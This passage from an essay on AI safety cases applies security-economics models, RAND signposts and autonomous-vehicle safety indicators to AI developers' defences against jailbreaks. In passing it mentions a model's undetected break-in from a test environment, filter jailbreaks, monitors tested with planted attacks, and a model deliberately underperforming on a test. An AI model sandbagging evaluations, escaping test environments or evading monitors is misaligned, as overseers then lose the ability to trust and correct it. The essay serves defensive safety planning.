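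Böhme and Moore's real-world example is British payment cards. The banks correctly judged that fraud in shops was the weakest link, and that fraud fell once customers had to enter a PIN. But the banks did not foresee how quickly criminals would then move to foreign cash machines and to purchases where no card is present.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, prove a more general result. Their defender starts without knowing the system's weak points. After each attack, it moves some of its budget towards the routes the attacker used and away from the others, without overreacting to the latest attack. Over enough rounds, the ratio of the attacker's payoff to the cost of attacking is at most slightly higher than it would be against the best fixed plan, even one made by somebody who knew every weakness in advance.

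The proof requires that no single attack can be catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget freely. The defender must also see the attacks. An AI developer can't assume it will, since the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first condition matters so much. Suppose a defence costs c, and there is a chance q that attackers will use the weakness it covers. Defending now costs c. Waiting costs nothing if the attack never comes, and L + c if it does, where L is the loss before the defender can respond. Waiting is cheaper on average only if

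L / c < (1 − q) / q

If the chance of attack, q, is 10 per cent, the defender should wait if the loss is less than nine times the cost of the defence. In Böhme and Moore's example, a successful attack costs $25,000, or 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, so waiting is often sensible. If the loss were 10,000 times the cost of the defence, the defender should wait only if q were below about 1 in 10,000. If the first failure helps someone release a pathogen, the company may never get a second round in which to use what it learned. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's losses, whereas most of the harm from such a failure would fall on other people.

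AI companies already rely heavily on reacting to failures. All four companies in the GAO tests said they had since improved their products, and Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Reacting is reasonable for jailbreaks that expose mildly harmful information. For the most dangerous requests, a company needs the failures to happen in tests, where a red team can play the attacker and nobody gets hurt. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model by letting the defender pay for secure engineering before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs.

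### Attackers who choose the weakest part

In the worked example, the weak claim fails by chance. The calculation changes if an attacker can see which part is weakest. Suppose the four figures are instead the chances that an attack on each of four safeguards would succeed. The attacker has one attempt and needs to get past only one safeguard, so the attacker's chance of success is the figure for the weakest. If the team divides its effort equally, that chance is 10 per cent. Putting three units on the weak safeguard lowers it to 2.5 per cent. A fourth unit there would cut that safeguard's figure to 1.25 per cent, but the attacker would switch to one of the others and have a 2 per cent chance.

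*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows that, in general, the best policy against chance is to concentrate resources where they do the most good, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread them so that the most vulnerable sites become less vulnerable. The paper's model assumes that each unit of effort is as useful as the last, which favours concentration. In the worked example, each unit helps less than the one before, so spreading some effort is sensible against chance too.

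Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, adds the possibility that attackers and defenders value targets differently. The attacker sees the defences and chooses the target with the highest value of

aᵢ × pᵢ

where aᵢ is what a successful attack on target i is worth to the attacker and pᵢ is its chance of success. The defender loses a different amount, dᵢ, and does not know the attacker's values.

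This can make a target too secure. Suppose the attacker values target A at 10 and target B at 6, and an attack on either has an even chance of success. The attacker prefers A, since 10 × 0.5 = 5 is more than 6 × 0.5 = 3. The defender would lose 4 if A fell and 20 if B fell, so its expected loss is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the defender strengthens A until attacks on it succeed only 20 per cent of the time, an attack on A is worth only 2 to the attacker, who switches to B. The defender's expected loss then rises to 20 × 0.5 = 10. Bier concludes that a defender may do best to leave a minor target undefended, and that occasional small attacks can be a sign the strategy is working.

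An AI developer should be careful with that conclusion, because it assumes that attackers would accept one target in place of another. Someone who wants to commit fraud is unlikely to turn to pathogens just because the fraud filter has improved. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may know several ways past the filters, but they all lead to the same harm, so the developer gains nothing by leaving one open as a decoy.

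Attackers can also move between companies, since some leading models are much easier to break than others. A novice who can't get past the stronger safeguards can try a weaker model. The company with the stronger safeguards could then be right that its own model adds little risk, even though the public is hardly any safer. In Bier's model, separate defenders spend more in total than a single one would, because each benefits from pushing attacks onto the others. But Bier notes that they spend less when one defender's work protects the rest, as with computer viruses, because each then has a reason to leave the work to others. Companies that share the jailbreaks they find are closer to the virus case.

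Bier's model suggests that defending similar weaknesses one by one isn't worthwhile when there are very many of them. If there are N equally attractive targets, each has a 1 in N chance of attack. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 million, and a $50,000 defence would cut its chance of success from 100 to 50 per cent. With ten targets, each defence saves $500,000 on average, ignoring that attackers may move to another target. With 1,000 targets, it saves only $5,000, which is less than it costs. Bier recommends making every attack take more effort, because an attacker gives up when even the best target isn't worth the effort. For jailbreaks, this favours measures such as closing accounts quickly over blocking one phrasing after another.

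### Keeping some effort in reserve

All of these plans divide the budget among parts the team has already listed, but a team could also reserve some effort for a failure that isn't on the list. In the worked example, reserving one unit and sharing the other three equally raises the risk from the four known claims to 15.0 per cent, up from 12.7. The reserve is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from unlisted failures enough to offset that increase.

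Suppose there is a fifth claim that nobody wrote down, and that the spare unit would halve its chance of failure if the problem came to light before it did any harm. If the unit has no other use later, the reserve pays under these conditions:

| Chance that the unwritten claim fails | The reserve pays if a warning comes in time |
|---|---|
| 5% | never |
| 10% | more than 49% of the time |
| 20% | more than 22% of the time |

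A reserve is therefore most useful when the team expects large omissions and is likely to notice them early. NASA's comparison of predicted and actual launch failures suggests that omissions are largest in new designs developed under time pressure, which describes most frontier AI models. In practice, the team would usually lose less by holding a reserve than assumed here, because if it received no warning, it could still use the unit of effort on the known claims before release.

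The reserve can be money, staff whom the company can reassign, or the ability to withdraw a feature within hours. Anthropic showed in 2026 that it has some of the last two, when it moved product engineers to security work and later cut its internal evaluations off from the internet. But there is no public sign that Anthropic or its competitors set aside a fixed share of safety effort for problems they haven't thought of.

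### Signposts for assumptions

Anyone who holds effort in reserve needs a warning of when to use it. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for deciding in advance what would count as a warning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method for the US Army, which could no longer plan for a single likely future after the Cold War. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

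1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Identify which of them could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold (or to fail, if that would be better).
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

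The example safety case assumes that no novice gets past the filters in less than two weeks. The assumption is important because the company allows itself a month to respond to a new jailbreak, and vulnerable because the AI Security Institute has already built an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks. A useful signpost would be a freely available tool that lets an untrained tester get answers to the whole set of harmful requests within two weeks. As a shaping action, the company could detect and ban automated attacks sooner. As a hedge, it could build a stricter filter now and keep it ready to switch on within a day.

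The method suits the most common kind of failure in the six accidents, in which an old belief had kept a part out of the analysis. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which describes a later book by Dewar, attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders did not expect to fail or had forgotten they were making. The belief that the rock at Oroville was good fits this description. The first step is still the hard part, because a team has to notice that it is assuming something. Dewar and colleagues recommend interviews and observation as well as reading the plans, since organisations rarely write down all their assumptions.

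We lack evidence that the method prevents failures. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that following a single plan over time can't prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. They judge their method by whether planners find it useful. That is a low standard, since planners found the pre-mortem useful long before anyone compared its results with a real failure.

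AI developers already use some signposts. DeepMind's framework sets a threshold at which the company stops relying on inability, and Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost is of little use if nobody can tell whether it has been passed, and that it must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. They had military opponents in mind, but the second warning applies equally to a model that deliberately does badly on a test.

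### Safety performance indicators

Driverless car engineers have attached measurements to the claims in a safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains how this works under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. A safety performance indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and the claim it bears on. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its safety case.

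A claim that a car avoids pedestrians, for example, depends on a sub-claim that it detects them. The number of pedestrians a camera misses is only a metric. It becomes an indicator when engineers work out how many misses the car can tolerate, given its other sensors, and tie that limit to the sub-claim. Koopman and Kane distinguish leading indicators such as this one from lagging indicators such as the number of collisions. A company that must prevent even a first failure has to rely on leading indicators.

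A single incident may not be enough to falsify a claim in a safety case. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If the claim is true and incidents occur independently, a fleet that drives that far will still have at least one incident about 63 per cent of the time, three or more about 8 per cent of the time, and four or more about 2 per cent of the time. The company therefore has to collect data from the whole fleet and decide beforehand how many incidents would falsify the claim. TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes a reporting process in which regulators use such data to check a manufacturer against the safety case it submitted for approval.

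The same method would work for several claims in AI safety cases:

| Claim | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The filters run wherever they are needed | Share of conversations that pass through them, on every platform | Anything below 100% |
| Test environments have no internet access | Automatic attempts to reach an outside address before each run | One success |
| Novices need at least two weeks to get past the filters | Time that hired testers need for the full set of requests | Less than two weeks |
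| Monitoring catches a misbehaving model | Share of planted attacks that the monitor flags | A minimum set before the test |

The first two indicators would take little effort, and they cover failures that lasted for months at Anthropic. The third relies on hired testers, who are supposed to be better than novices, so a fast result from them would be a warning rather than proof that the claim is false. The last can only measure how well the monitor catches the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant.

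An indicator also needs a written claim to measure against. If nobody had written down that the filters must run on contractor platforms, a dashboard could have shown full coverage of the public product while the gap on those platforms remained. The metric has to be based on a list of every place where people can access the model, and somebody other than the filter team should compile that list.

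AI developers collect many of the necessary measurements. Anthropic has tested its monitors on recorded attacks, and outside testers publish how long safeguards hold and how often attacks succeed. But these measurements don't seem to be linked to the safety case. No major AI developer appears to have published a full set of indicators that gives each measurement a threshold fixed in advance and names the claim the company will withdraw if the measurement crosses that threshold.
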